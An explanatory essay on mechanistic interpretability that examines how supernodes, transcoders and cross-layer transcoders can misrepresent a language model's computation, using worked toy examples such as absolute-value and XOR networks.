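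Different evidence would support each kind of grouping, and similar labels are not enough for either. If several features are parts of one thing, their activations should usually rise and fall together, and their combined effect should match that of a single mechanism in the original model. If they are examples of one kind, a researcher should be able to replace one with another without affecting the later steps in the diagram.

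### Does a supernode have a value?

In a constructive abstraction, such as the logic circuit for the equality task, each high-level variable has a fixed group of low-level variables and a map from the group's state to the variable's value. Supernodes only partly meet these requirements.

A supernode's members can change from prompt to prompt. Different "during" features would make up the "say during" group on another prompt, and the "synergy" feature belongs with Michael Jordan only because of one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study whether a mechanism carries over to other prompts. Addition could be an exception. Before looking at any particular problem, a researcher could define the "_6 + _9" group as all features whose grids show that pattern, and then test the same group on all 10,000 problems.

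Ameisen and colleagues report a supernode's state as the total activity of its features, relative to the normal run. Suppose a supernode has two features, which write to a later feature with weights 2 and 0.5. If their activities are 3 and 1, they contribute 2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 6.5 to the later feature's input. If their activities are 1 and 3, they contribute 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. The total activity is 4 in both cases, so the total alone isn't enough to predict what the later feature will do. Setting the supernode to 4 could therefore mean many different interventions with different effects.

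The total activity of two features predicts their effect on a later feature if both write to it with the same weight. If both weights are 2, the contribution is always twice the total. The neurons h1 and h2 in the equality network have this property, because every later neuron receives them with equal weights and so responds only to their sum. If the weights differ, a weighted total such as 2a + 0.5b may work, where a and b are the two activities, but only if the weights stay in the same proportion for every later feature. Suppose the two features also write to another target, with weights 0.5 and 2. Activities of 3 and 1 then contribute 6.5 to the first target and 3.5 to the second, while activities of 1 and 3 do the reverse. A single number cannot predict both effects, so the group needs two. The researchers' requirement that a group's members push later nodes in the same direction is much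 weaker, since weights of 2 and 0.5 satisfy it.

The total may still be adequate if the two features' activities always have the same ratio. If that ratio is three to one, a total of 4 can only mean 3 and 1. The abstraction would then be right for the states that ordinary prompts produce, but might fail when an intervention changes the ratio.

The suppression experiments are badly suited to finding such failures because they multiply every feature in a group by the same factor, so the group's total and its contribution change in proportion whatever the weights are. For example, reversing activities of 3 and 1 changes the total from 4 to −4 and the contribution from 6.5 to −6.5. The problem can appear one step later, when the suppression leaves another supernode at, say, half its normal total. With the weights above, a total of 2 could mean activities of 2 and 0, which contribute 4, or of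 0 and 2, which contribute 1, and the chart would show the same bar for both. A more direct test would swap the activities of features within a group, which keeps the total the same, and check whether anything later changes.

Grouping can also create loops. Suppose a feature at layer 3 excites one at layer 5, which excites one at layer 8. If a researcher puts the features at layers 3 and 8 into one supernode and the feature at layer 5 into another, each supernode affects the other. The model has no such loop, and a causal model that computes its variables in order can't contain one. Splitting the group into an early and a late part removes the loop but makes the diagram more complicated.

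The addition diagram's predictions are fairly good at a coarse level. It correctly predicts which groups weaken when the researchers suppress another, but not the answers of 98 and 91. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as "very coarse" because they usually change several features at once and check only the direction of the effects, whereas the underlying graph makes predictions about individual features and amounts.

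### Groups from probe prompts

Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher an hour or two, and other researchers might group the same features differently. Several recent methods automate this work and let researchers compare groupings using a common score.

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they behave on related prompts. The features come from cross-layer transcoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. The method records how active each feature is at every word of these probes. One feature is most active on "is" in the original prompt, which could have several explanations. Across the probes, it is active on "is", "the" and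 "as", always shortly before the word "capital", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

Fixed thresholds sort the features into four roles. Some respond to one word, some respond to several words for a related concept, some are active all over the prompt, and some promote an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. For the Dallas prompt, this method grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The resulting diagram had a completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for a public diagram made by a human with 21 features in five groups. Some of that difference is unsurprising, since the automatic diagram has over twenty times as many features.

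Birardi and Paulo test the groups causally by trying to replace one entity with another. To replace Indiana with Minnesota, for example, they reverse the groups for Indiana and Indianapolis, amplify those for Minnesota and Saint Paul, and check whether the model names the new capital. Across 2,450 pairs of US states, the replacement succeeded for 72.8%. It succeeded for 0.7% when they used random features matched in number and layer, and for 4.2% when they used the features with the most influence in the graph. Success rates in three other domains ranged from 18.9% for paintings to 77.8% for books.

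The 72.8% counts a pair as a success if any of several settings worked. For each pair, the researchers tried every combination of the groups for the city, the state and the capital, and searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. With all three groups at the default strength, the rate was about 31%. The random features also had a strength search, so the search doesn't explain the gap between them and the groups. But the 72.8% doesn't measure how often someone could predict a swap's result in advance. The strengths that worked were also mostly around 2.4 or 6.9 times the recorded activity, whereas a true interchange intervention would set the features to the values they have on the other prompt.

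The human-made groups did about as well as the automatic ones. When Dallas was the target, they redirected the model from 38 of the 49 other states, compared with 40 for the automatic groups, while amplifying an average of 4 features instead of about 97. A method can therefore add dozens of features to a group with little effect on this score, so the score is a poor guide to which features belong in a group.

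Some failed interventions show what is wrong with a label. When the researchers tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. They conclude that the group named after Kansas seems to represent cities in Kansas, so a prediction based on its plausible name would have been wrong.

In three of the four domains, their random control features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, though without steering the model to any particular alternative. Suppression of the original answer is therefore weak evidence that a group does what its label suggests. The experiments on 36+59 give stronger evidence because they show which later groups weaken and which don't.

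Birardi and Paulo do not claim to have identified the model's own variables. They also found that their four roles are coarser than the patterns in the data, where several clustering methods found eight to thirteen groups. They compared their supernodes with the human-made groups for Dallas, but not with groups made by any other method, such as clustering.

### Groups from effects and groups from descriptions

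*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron and prompt, the researchers compute how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the likeliest next tokens. They score how similar two neurons are on each list, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 or less means no similarity. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18 rather than their average of 0.5. A clustering algorithm then uses the combined scores to divide the neurons into groups, and the researchers choose the number of groups by hand.

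The grouping is meant to put neurons with similar roles together, avoid one huge group, and keep neurons with opposite effects on the output apart. On questions about state capitals with 64 groups, 0.0% of the pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% for k-means, a standard clustering method. But similarity within groups was modest, with a silhouette score of 0.19, where a score near 1 means the groups are well separated and a score near 0 means they overlap. So the neurons don't fall into clearly distinct groups, and the boundaries depend partly on the method and the number of groups chosen.

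Some of the groups nevertheless have clear effects. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers set the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, that probability fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Without a group labelled "capital city first token", the model gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. Most of the other groups had little effect on their own.

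A more practical test used a prompt from a user with five leftover pills. The model recommended taking all of them at once in 28% of its responses. When the researchers switched off a group of features that responds to the word "pills" and seems to promote safe advice, the rate rose to 88%. Switching off another group, labelled "urgent medication reminders", eliminated harmful answers. But they suspect that this group is responsible for following instructions in general, so its label reflects the setting where they found it more than its role.

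This method comes closer than the others to what an abstraction needs because it compares the effects of neurons. But it compares only the pattern of those effects and ignores their size, so two neurons that push the same outputs with weights of 2 and 0.5 count as perfectly similar. It also compares only effects on the final outputs, so it can group two neurons that reach the same output through different intermediate steps. Finally, it averages the effects of all the neurons in a group before describing them, which can hide the differences that make the group's total ambiguous.

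In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler approach. A language model describes each transcoder feature from five texts that strongly activate it and from the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The language model forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features to them, and then merges or removes groups that seem redundant or irrelevant. This costs about 5 to 60 cents per graph.

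To score a group, a second step summarises it in a description, and a language model then tries to pick out the one feature among ten that belongs to it. The model succeeded 93.4% of the time for the automatic groups, 66.6% for human-made groups and 22.1% for random ones. This doesn't show that the automatic groups are better, because the method sorts features by their descriptions and the test checks whether descriptions match. A human who groups features by their role on the prompt might put the "synergy" feature with Michael Jordan, which would lower the group's score. In another test, where the language model had to recognise texts that activate a group's features, the automatic and human-made groups scored almost the same, at 83.2% and 81.8%.

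The method works well when the meaning of a word matters. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it. But the method does not use each feature's layer, its position in the prompt or the arrows between features. Patel and colleagues also found its labels too coarse to recover the known structure of arithmetic.

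Ameisen and colleagues made the same kind of mistake when they labelled addition features from text examples alone. They thought a "_6 + _9" feature represented a sum ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 tended to follow it in the examples. Someone who relied on that label would have grouped the feature with the features it activates, and the lookup step would have disappeared from the diagram. They noticed the error because they could check the feature on all 10,000 problems, which isn't possible for a group labelled "harmful request" or "unknown entity".

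## The absolute value function: the same outputs by a different mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues could check the "_6 + _9" feature on every addition problem, but this showed only what the transcoder's feature does. The original model may have nothing that corresponds to it. To see how a transcoder can acquire a feature the original lacks, we need an original whose mechanism we already know. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses a single layer that computes absolute values. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, but its main example is simple enough to check by hand.

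The concern arose when researchers moved from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. Olah thinks an autoencoder's features are a valid description of what the activations contain if they are readable and account for the activations. But a transcoder with readable features and a small error can still be wrong about the computation. Olah admits underestimating how big a change the move to transcoders was.

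### A layer that has no notion of p

The original layer has two neurons for each input number:

- yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

If xᵢ is −0.4, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. In the training data, each input number is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder learned almost exactly the original's neurons, with one feature for ReLU(xᵢ) and another for ReLU(−xᵢ).

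Olah then changed the data and left the original layer alone. In 5% of the examples, the input was now the same point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder learned a new feature, which adds this to the output:

- p × ReLU(g p·x − b)

Training sets g and b. The feature detects p and writes p, which Olah calls a datapoint feature. The transcoder still has features for the first three inputs, but their directions have tilted so that they stay off at p. The original layer does nothing special at p. Three of its neurons are active, each because of its own input.

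A datapoint feature can be accurate, because language models probably do memorise some passages and a good transcoder should have features for them. But a feature that reflects real memorisation looks the same as one that exists only in the transcoder, so someone who found a feature for a well-known paragraph might wrongly conclude that the original model had memorised it.

Olah could identify the datapoint feature by comparing the transcoder with a list of the circuits it ought to have learned. A simple score also separates the two kinds of feature. The score is the length of what a feature writes at p, measured along the direction of p, minus the largest of its first three entries. A feature that writes (1, 1, 1) scores about 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. One that writes (1, 0, 0) would score 0.58 − 1, which is negative and counts as zero. For a language model, nobody has a list of the circuits to expect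 or knows which datapoints to check.

### Why it takes both repetition and a sparsity penalty

The datapoint feature lowers the transcoder's sparsity penalty. Suppose the penalty is roughly λ for each active feature. The faithful solution has three active features at p, for a penalty of 3λ, while the datapoint feature handles p alone, for a penalty of λ. If p makes up a fraction r of the training data, the datapoint feature reduces the average penalty per example by 2rλ, or 0.1λ when r is 5%.

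A feature for x₁ can stay off at p by subtracting some multiple of x₂ and x₃. But then its output is too small when x₁ and x₂ are both positive, and it may become active when x₂ is negative and x₁ is zero. These errors remain after training if the saving from keeping the feature off at p outweighs them.

This is why datapoint features need both repetition and the penalty. Without repetition, an input like p would almost never occur, so a feature for it would barely reduce the loss. If there were no penalty, a datapoint feature would bring no improvement, because the two plain features per input already give zero error. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed, which is consistent with the rough formula 2rλ.

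Transcoders for language models meet both conditions, because their training always rewards sparsity and large text collections contain a lot of repetition, such as software licences and legal boilerplate. Ameisen and colleagues hope that training on broad data will keep their transcoders close to the original model's mechanisms. Broad data probably helps, but it can include repeated text, and the random examples in the toy problem already covered the full range of every input.

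### Right at p and wrong beside it

A simplified datapoint feature computes p × ReLU(p·x − 2). We assume that the features for the first three inputs stay off at p and close to it. At p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the feature's activity is 1 and the output is p, which is correct. At (0.9, 1, 1), with zeros elsewhere, the dot product is 2.9 and the activity is 0.9, so the transcoder's first three outputs are (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The original gives (0.9, 1, 1).

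Ordinary test data would rarely reveal the datapoint feature's mistakes. No input exceeds 1, so the feature is active only if all three inputs are positive and add up to more than 2. Three random numbers between −1 and 1 meet this condition one time in 48. If each input is nonzero only one time in ten, the feature is active on about one random example in 48,000.

The difference is easy to see in the Jacobian, the matrix of a layer's slopes at a given input. The entry in row i and column j is the amount by which output i changes per unit of change in input j. For the first three inputs and outputs at p, the two Jacobians are:

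| | Original | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

In the transcoder, lowering the first input lowers every output, because each output depends on all three inputs rather than only on its own, as in the original.

### Training the slopes to match

Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a term to the transcoder's training loss that penalises the difference between the two Jacobians:

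- ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. At p it equals 6, because six entries are 1 where they should be 0.

Olah argues that slopes are better to compare than weights, because many sets of weights describe the same layer. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights while halving its output weights, changes neither the layer's behaviour nor its Jacobian. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum of one matrix for each active neuron, built from that neuron's input and output weights, so its values across many inputs also carry information about which neurons are active together.

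Still, two layers with the same Jacobian everywhere can have different units. The absolute value of x also equals 2 ReLU(x) − x, which needs only one neuron and a linear term. Its slopes match those of the two-neuron version on both sides of zero. So Jacobian matching can push a transcoder towards the right function, but it can't guarantee that the transcoder splits the function into the same parts as the original layer.

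Computing full Jacobians would take a great deal of computation. If a model's vectors have 4,096 entries, each Jacobian has nearly 17 million, and there is a new one for every token. Olah's shortcut is to multiply both matrices by a random vector v and compare the results, which needs only ordinary backpropagation. Up to a constant, the average squared difference over many random vectors equals the full sum. Suppose v has three entries, each +1 or −1 at random. At p, the squared difference is 12 if all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 3 + 3 = 6, which matches the full sum.

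In the toy problem, the extra term removed the datapoint feature. The features for the first three inputs remained slightly tilted, so the transcoder only nearly matched the original model's neurons.

A transcoder could also get the Jacobian right at a datapoint without fixing the underlying error. This resembles gradient masking in work on adversarial robustness, in which a network's slopes change but its weakness to adversarial inputs remains. Suppose the transcoder keeps its datapoint feature and adds ReLU(100x₂ − 99.99), which writes to the first output with weight −0.01. At p, the new feature's activity is 0.01, so it changes the output by only −0.0001. But its contribution to the output has slope −1, which cancels the wrong Jacobian entry linking the second input to the first output. A few more such features would make the whole Jacobian correct at p. If x₂ drops below 0.9999, the feature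 switches off and the error returns.

A penalty proportional to activity barely discourages this trick, while the tanh penalty discourages it more. Olah also suggests penalising each active feature by the product of the sizes of its input and output weights. Here that product is 100 × 0.01 = 1, the same as for the ordinary feature ReLU(x₁).

### How much of the Jacobian to copy

Olah does not think a perfect match is desirable, because of superposition. Suppose a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When the feature is active, the Jacobian should have one strong direction for the feature and nine weak ones from whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder that copied all ten directions would copy the interference from other features along with the feature itself.

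This argument depends on how much superposition there is. If neurons are as unmixed as Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap suggest, more of the weak directions may be real computation, so there is less reason to ignore them. The uncertainty also makes the test hard to use, because a researcher who finds a poor match can't tell how much of it comes from blur and how much from a fault in the transcoder.

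### Attempts on language models

Nobody seems to have published a language-model transcoder trained with Jacobian matching. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does use Jacobians in training on language models, but to make each output feature of an MLP depend on few input features, rather than to make a replacement respond as the original does. It trains one autoencoder on the MLP's input and another on its output, and pushes most of the slopes between their features towards zero.

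*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* shows that small errors in activations are not enough on a real model either. Without an extra training term called a bridging loss, the activation errors stayed low, but the predictions diverged much more when the researchers replaced only some of the layers.

Another approach, from Lindsey, Chen and colleagues' *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replaces transcoder features with units that each apply a linear map to the layer's input when active. A transcoder feature always writes in one direction, so at any input it adds a matrix of rank one to the Jacobian. In the table for p, the transcoder's matrix has rank one, because all its rows are the same, while the original's has rank three. At least three features must be active to match the original, so Jacobian matching conflicts with the sparsity penalty.

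The new units can have a much higher rank, up to 512 in the versions trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the 18-layer research model, their Jacobians matched the original's substantially better than a transcoder's did with the same number of active units. In the middle layer of Haiku, they gave better reconstructions for a given sparsity than transcoders trained with about a thousand times as much computation.

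However, they are harder to interpret because a unit has no fixed output direction. Researchers need separate autoencoders to find out what a unit reads and writes, and must label each arrow in a graph with the units that carried it. Some units seem to do sensible things, but many arrows pass through units that respond to common words such as "is", and the role of these units is unclear.

*Sparse Transformer* provides a case between the toy and a language model, because its network's true output vectors are known. The transcoder's output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, an angle of about 45 degrees. Its normalised error was only 0.01, so it reproduced the network's outputs much more closely than it recovered the output vectors.

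### Matching every step

Olah also gives a reason why transcoders can't go too far wrong. Many algorithms can sort a list, so the sorted result doesn't show which one a program used. Suppose the list is 3, 2, 1. A program that swaps neighbours passes through 2, 3, 1 and 2, 1, 3 before it reaches 1, 2, 3. One that swaps the smallest number into first place reaches 1, 2, 3 in one step. If the two programs had to have the same list in memory after every step, they would probably have to use the same algorithm.

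Transcoders are similarly constrained, because each one has to predict the output of a particular MLP using a single layer of nonlinear units. Per-layer transcoders can't match every MLP's output and still reach the final answer by a completely different series of steps. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their features can write to several later layers.

This limits the divergence between layers but allows some within each layer. The absolute value problem has only one layer, so the transcoder already had to match every step, and it still learned a datapoint feature. In a deep network, this could happen at any layer.

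### Faithfulness and simplicity

Olah divides most worries about transcoders into mechanistic faithfulness and simplicity. Simplicity concerns whether the transcoder captures the mechanism in the cleanest way. For example, a model might represent a quantity as a position on a curve, and a transcoder might approximate the curve with many separate features. That description could be accurate but tedious to read. Olah thinks this makes the model harder to understand, whereas unfaithfulness undermines the reason for doing mechanistic interpretability at all. Even an untidy transcoder can teach us true things if it is faithful.

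Lindsey, Chen and colleagues accept that the lookup-table description of addition is "accurate in some sense", but they think it misses a geometric structure that would explain the arithmetic more compactly. If they are right, the "_6 + _9" features describe addition less simply than they could, and they may also be unfaithful if the original model never treats such pairs of digits as separate cases.

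In the toy problem, simplicity and faithfulness conflict. The datapoint feature describes what happens at p more simply, with one active unit instead of three, which is why training selects it. Someone who judged the two transcoders by how few features they use on p would choose the unfaithful one.

### Parts, abstraction or separate model

The transcoder trained without repetition is close to a decomposition of the original layer, since its features are nearly the same as the original's neurons. This should still hold for the features of the fourth and later inputs after p is added to the training data, since the repetition gives no reason for them to change. The datapoint feature is not part of the original layer, so a single transcoder can contain both features that match parts of the original and features that don't.

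At p, the transcoder with the simplified datapoint feature gives exactly the right output, but that only shows that it and the original network share the trivial abstraction from inputs to outputs. An abstraction with an intermediate variable for "p is present" would also have to predict what happens when the inputs change separately, and it fails at (0.9, 1, 1). Near p, the transcoder is a separate model that agrees with the original at one point. The two can disagree even within the range of the training data, on combinations that the data rarely contains.

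The usual steering experiments could miss this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that interventions provide a partly independent check on a replacement model, because a wrong account would tend to predict effects that don't appear in the original. But if a researcher suppresses the datapoint feature by subtracting its contribution, (1, 1, 1), from the original layer's output at p, the output falls to zero, as the transcoder predicts, and any later layers respond accordingly. Halving the contribution also produces the predicted result.

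An experiment has to change the layer's input to expose the difference, and the direction of the change matters. If a researcher lowers all three inputs from 1 to 0.9, each of the original's outputs falls by 0.1 and each of the transcoder's by 0.3. The two output changes point in the same direction and differ only in size, so their cosine similarity is 1, and a test based on it would miss the error. If the researcher lowers only the first input, the cosine similarity is about 0.58, which reveals that the transcoder ties together three outputs that the original computes separately.

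## From Copenhagen to Denmark: steps that a cross-layer transcoder skips

A cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent the order of steps across layers, as well as going wrong within a layer. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should continue with "Denmark". The graph they build with per-layer transcoders has a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder, all of these collapse into features at layer 1.

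They measure the effect by the average length of the paths from the prompt's tokens to the output, weighted by each path's influence. If half of the influence travelled along paths of two arrows and half along paths of four, the average would be three. With 10 million features in each case, they report an average of 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 for the per-layer ones. These figures appear beside two graphs for a capital-city analogy, apparently this one, so they seem to be averages over the paths for one prompt rather than over many prompts. Cross-layer graphs also have shorter paths on a larger set of ordinary text passages, but the paper shows that result as a curve and gives no average.

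Shorter paths probably help explain why the cross-layer transcoder had a much higher replacement score than the per-layer transcoders (0.61 against 0.37) on the patent text that continues with "telephone", although their completeness scores were almost the same (0.80 and 0.78). At every step, part of the influence comes from errors instead of features. If features supply 80% of the input at each step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps about 0.8^2.3, or 60%, of the influence. At 78% and 3.7 steps, it keeps about 40%. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the close match with the replacement scores is partly luck, but it suggests that much of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage comes from taking fewer steps. The score would rise in the same way even if the original model did take the steps that the graph leaves out.

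### The case for merging

Ameisen and colleagues have good reasons to want shorter paths. In many language models, the residual stream's vectors grow longer from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by that length before each sublayer reads the stream. Anything written early therefore fades unless later layers write it again. If the vectors grow by 10% per layer, they are about five times as long after 17 layers, and a component that no layer has reinforced has about a fifth of its original relative size. To keep "Copenhagen" available to later layers, the model has to keep amplifying it. Seven Copenhagen features in a row would then be one piece of information that the model maintains, and listing them separately makes the graph longer without explaining more. A long chain also breaks if the transcoder at any one layer lacks the relevant feature.

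The idea of merging such features is older than circuit tracing. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced crosscoders, sparse networks that read from or write to several layers at once. One motivation was cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly compute one feature. Two consecutive MLPs receive nearly the same vector, since the second one's input is the first one's input plus a few additions. If the second MLP doesn't use those additions to compute a given feature, the two layers work in parallel, like two halves of one larger MLP.

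They also gave an example of how much a crosscoder can simplify a description. Two features are present in all five layers, and the model combines them into a third feature that is present in the last three layers. Separate autoencoders at each layer would find 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, with many arrows showing only that a feature persists from one layer to the next. An ideal crosscoder would find three features. But they warned, five months before the circuit tracing paper, that the resulting causal description "likely differs from that of the underlying model".

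Their own data show that layers do more than pass features along. Most crosscoder features pointed in more similar directions at different layers than chance would predict, but the directions still drifted substantially, even where the feature remained strong. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say it is an open question what the cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model. One hypothesis is that each MLP is partly linear and the connections capture how that linear part carries earlier features forward. In that case, per-layer transcoders with an added linear term should do about as well as cross-layer ones. On GPT-2, transcoders with the linear term had lower reconstruction errors than ordinary per-layer transcoders but generally no better replacement scores.

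In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph can't show this, because its Copenhagen features are already complete at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also has this dynamic, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful here. If a researcher suppressed the Denmark features halfway through the model, the later Copenhagen signal should weaken according to the per-layer graph but stay the same according to the cross-layer one.

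### A two-step network that becomes one step

For a language model, we don't know in advance which graph is right. Lange, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, therefore built a network whose steps they knew. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first MLP has four neurons and the second has one:

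- e = ReLU(a − b − 1) and f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
- g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
- i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, exactly one of e and f is 1, and if they are equal, both are 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. The sum e + f + g + h is therefore 2 only if both pairs differ, and i is 1 only in that case. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so there is no superposition.

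The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. Four of the eight each responded to one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four responded when one of the pairs was equal and cancelled the values that should be off. A per-layer transcoder also reproduced everything perfectly, but it kept the second step. Its second-layer features read only e to h and were active only when the answer was true.

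A simplified version shows how one layer can replace two. The feature ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 4 − 3 = 1 at (1, −1, 1, −1). Flipping the sign of any one input lowers the sum by 2 and turns the feature off. Three more features of this form, with a and b swapped, c and d swapped, or both, cover the other true cases, and the four features sum to i. Each is an entry in a lookup table, like the "_6 + _9" features in addition. None matches a neuron of the original model, whose neurons each take at most two of the four inputs.

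This shortcut needs many more features in larger problems. With ten pairs instead of two, the original design would need 21 neurons, whereas the lookup table would need 2^10 = 1,024 features for the true cases alone. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that such tables may be infeasible at scale. But the sparsity penalty applies only to active features, and only one of the 1,024 would be active on a true input. The table's size is therefore limited by the number of features in the transcoder, and the largest transcoders have tens of millions.

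### Why the penalty favours early features

The penalty on a cross-layer feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into one. If the feature writes a vector of length r to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length r√N, because squared lengths add up. If N separate features with the same activity each wrote one of these vectors, their lengths would total rN. With 16 layers, the length is 4r for the single feature and the total is 16r for the separate ones.

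This comparison holds when the penalty is roughly proportional to length. The tanh function in the actual penalty makes the added penalty for extra layers even smaller when a feature is strongly active. If the value inside the tanh is 2 for a feature that writes to one layer, the penalty is about 0.964 (times the overall coefficient). If the feature writes equally to four layers, the value doubles to 4 and the penalty is about 0.999. Writing to three more layers therefore adds about 0.035, while three more active features with a value of 2 would add about 2.9.

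In the XOR network, a second-layer feature that copied the original network's neuron would be active on four of the 16 inputs. The transcoder avoids these additional activations by giving a second decoder vector to first-layer features that are already active. If training instead keeps a fixed number of the most active features (the TopK method), it does not penalize extra decoder vectors.

In their 2024 crosscoder experiments, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues instead added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors layer by layer, so the penalty for writing to N layers was about N times the penalty for writing to one. They noted that penalizing the joint length of these vectors gives a better trade-off between total error and the total number of active features. The joint length therefore suits the goal of merging repeated features, but neither part of the training loss distinguishes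 a repeated feature from a skipped step.

### Leaving a step out and implying that it does nothing

An abstraction is allowed to leave out steps. The logic circuit for the equality network leaves out a whole layer, and the rule "the answer is true if both pairs differ" has no variables for e to h, yet it is exact for the XOR network on all 16 inputs. So a description is not wrong just because it goes from the inputs to the answer in one step.

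But the replacement model does contain the intermediate values. Its features write e to h into the residual stream, where nothing reads them. Suppose the input is (1, −1, 1, −1), for which e and g are both 1, and we set e to 0 after the first layer. The original computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes to false. In the replacement model, i stays at 1 because the first-layer features write it directly. The replacement model therefore includes the intermediate step but wrongly gives it no effect. As Lange and colleagues point out, removing the second-layer neuron also breaks the original, though the transcoder has no active feature at that layer.

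The usual suppression experiments on graphs could miss this error. Suppose a researcher suppresses the lookup feature for (1, −1, 1, −1) in the original by subtracting its contributions to e and g from the first layer's output. The second layer then receives zeros, and the answer changes to false. The graph predicts the same change, because its only arrow into the answer comes from that feature. To expose the skipped step, the researcher has to change an intermediate value separately from the feature that writes it.

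In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter asked for inputs on which the replacement model gives very different outputs from the original, arguing that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new kinds of input. Lange liked the idea of such a test but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs. Two models might both multiply any two numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would always match, but their internal steps would differ.

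The simplified lookup table gives some support to both sides. Its four features add up to exactly i for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, so testing new inputs from that range would not reveal any difference from the original. But outside that range, for example when a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original gives e = 2 and i = 1, while all four lookup features are 0. The missing step therefore matters even to someone who cares only about predictions, because it determines what happens in unfamiliar conditions. In a larger network, another component could also change e without changing a or b, which could change the original's answer but not the lookup table's.

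Another commenter suggested that a one-layer replacement could be faithful on this task, since a single MLP can compute the whole function. Lange answered that it can't be, because the original circuit has two steps and a cross-layer transcoder is meant to teach us how the original solved the task. In the XOR network, the cross-layer transcoder is a separate model, because it replaces a two-step mechanism with a one-step one.

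### Early features in real models

If training favours early features in the same way on language models, cross-layer transcoders should have more active features in early layers than per-layer transcoders do. Lange and colleagues trained both on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, with about 10,000 features per layer. In the cross-layer transcoder, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, which they trained jointly with a summed loss to make the comparison fair, had a similar number of active features in every layer.

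They also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using existing per-layer and cross-layer transcoders. They added up the positive arrows from features, layer by layer. The running total rose roughly evenly with depth for the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers for the cross-layer transcoder. According to the text, they used 60 prompts, divided equally between memorised passages, prompts written by hand and random sentences from the internet, but according to the figure caption they used 45.

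These results show that the two methods describe the same models very differently, but they don't show that the cross-layer description is wrong. A correctly merged Copenhagen feature would also sit in an early layer and write to many later ones. As Lange and colleagues point out, a feature that really persists from layer 0 to layer 10 can look identical to a shortcut past the layers in between.

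A cross-layer transcoder also doesn't always reduce a task to a lookup in the first two layers. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used one with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. The prompt was "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Most of the active features in the graph were in later layers, and the feature with the strongest arrow to "18" was in layer 8. This doesn't directly contradict the Gemma result, because Goodfire ranked features by their arrows to the output, which may favour late features.

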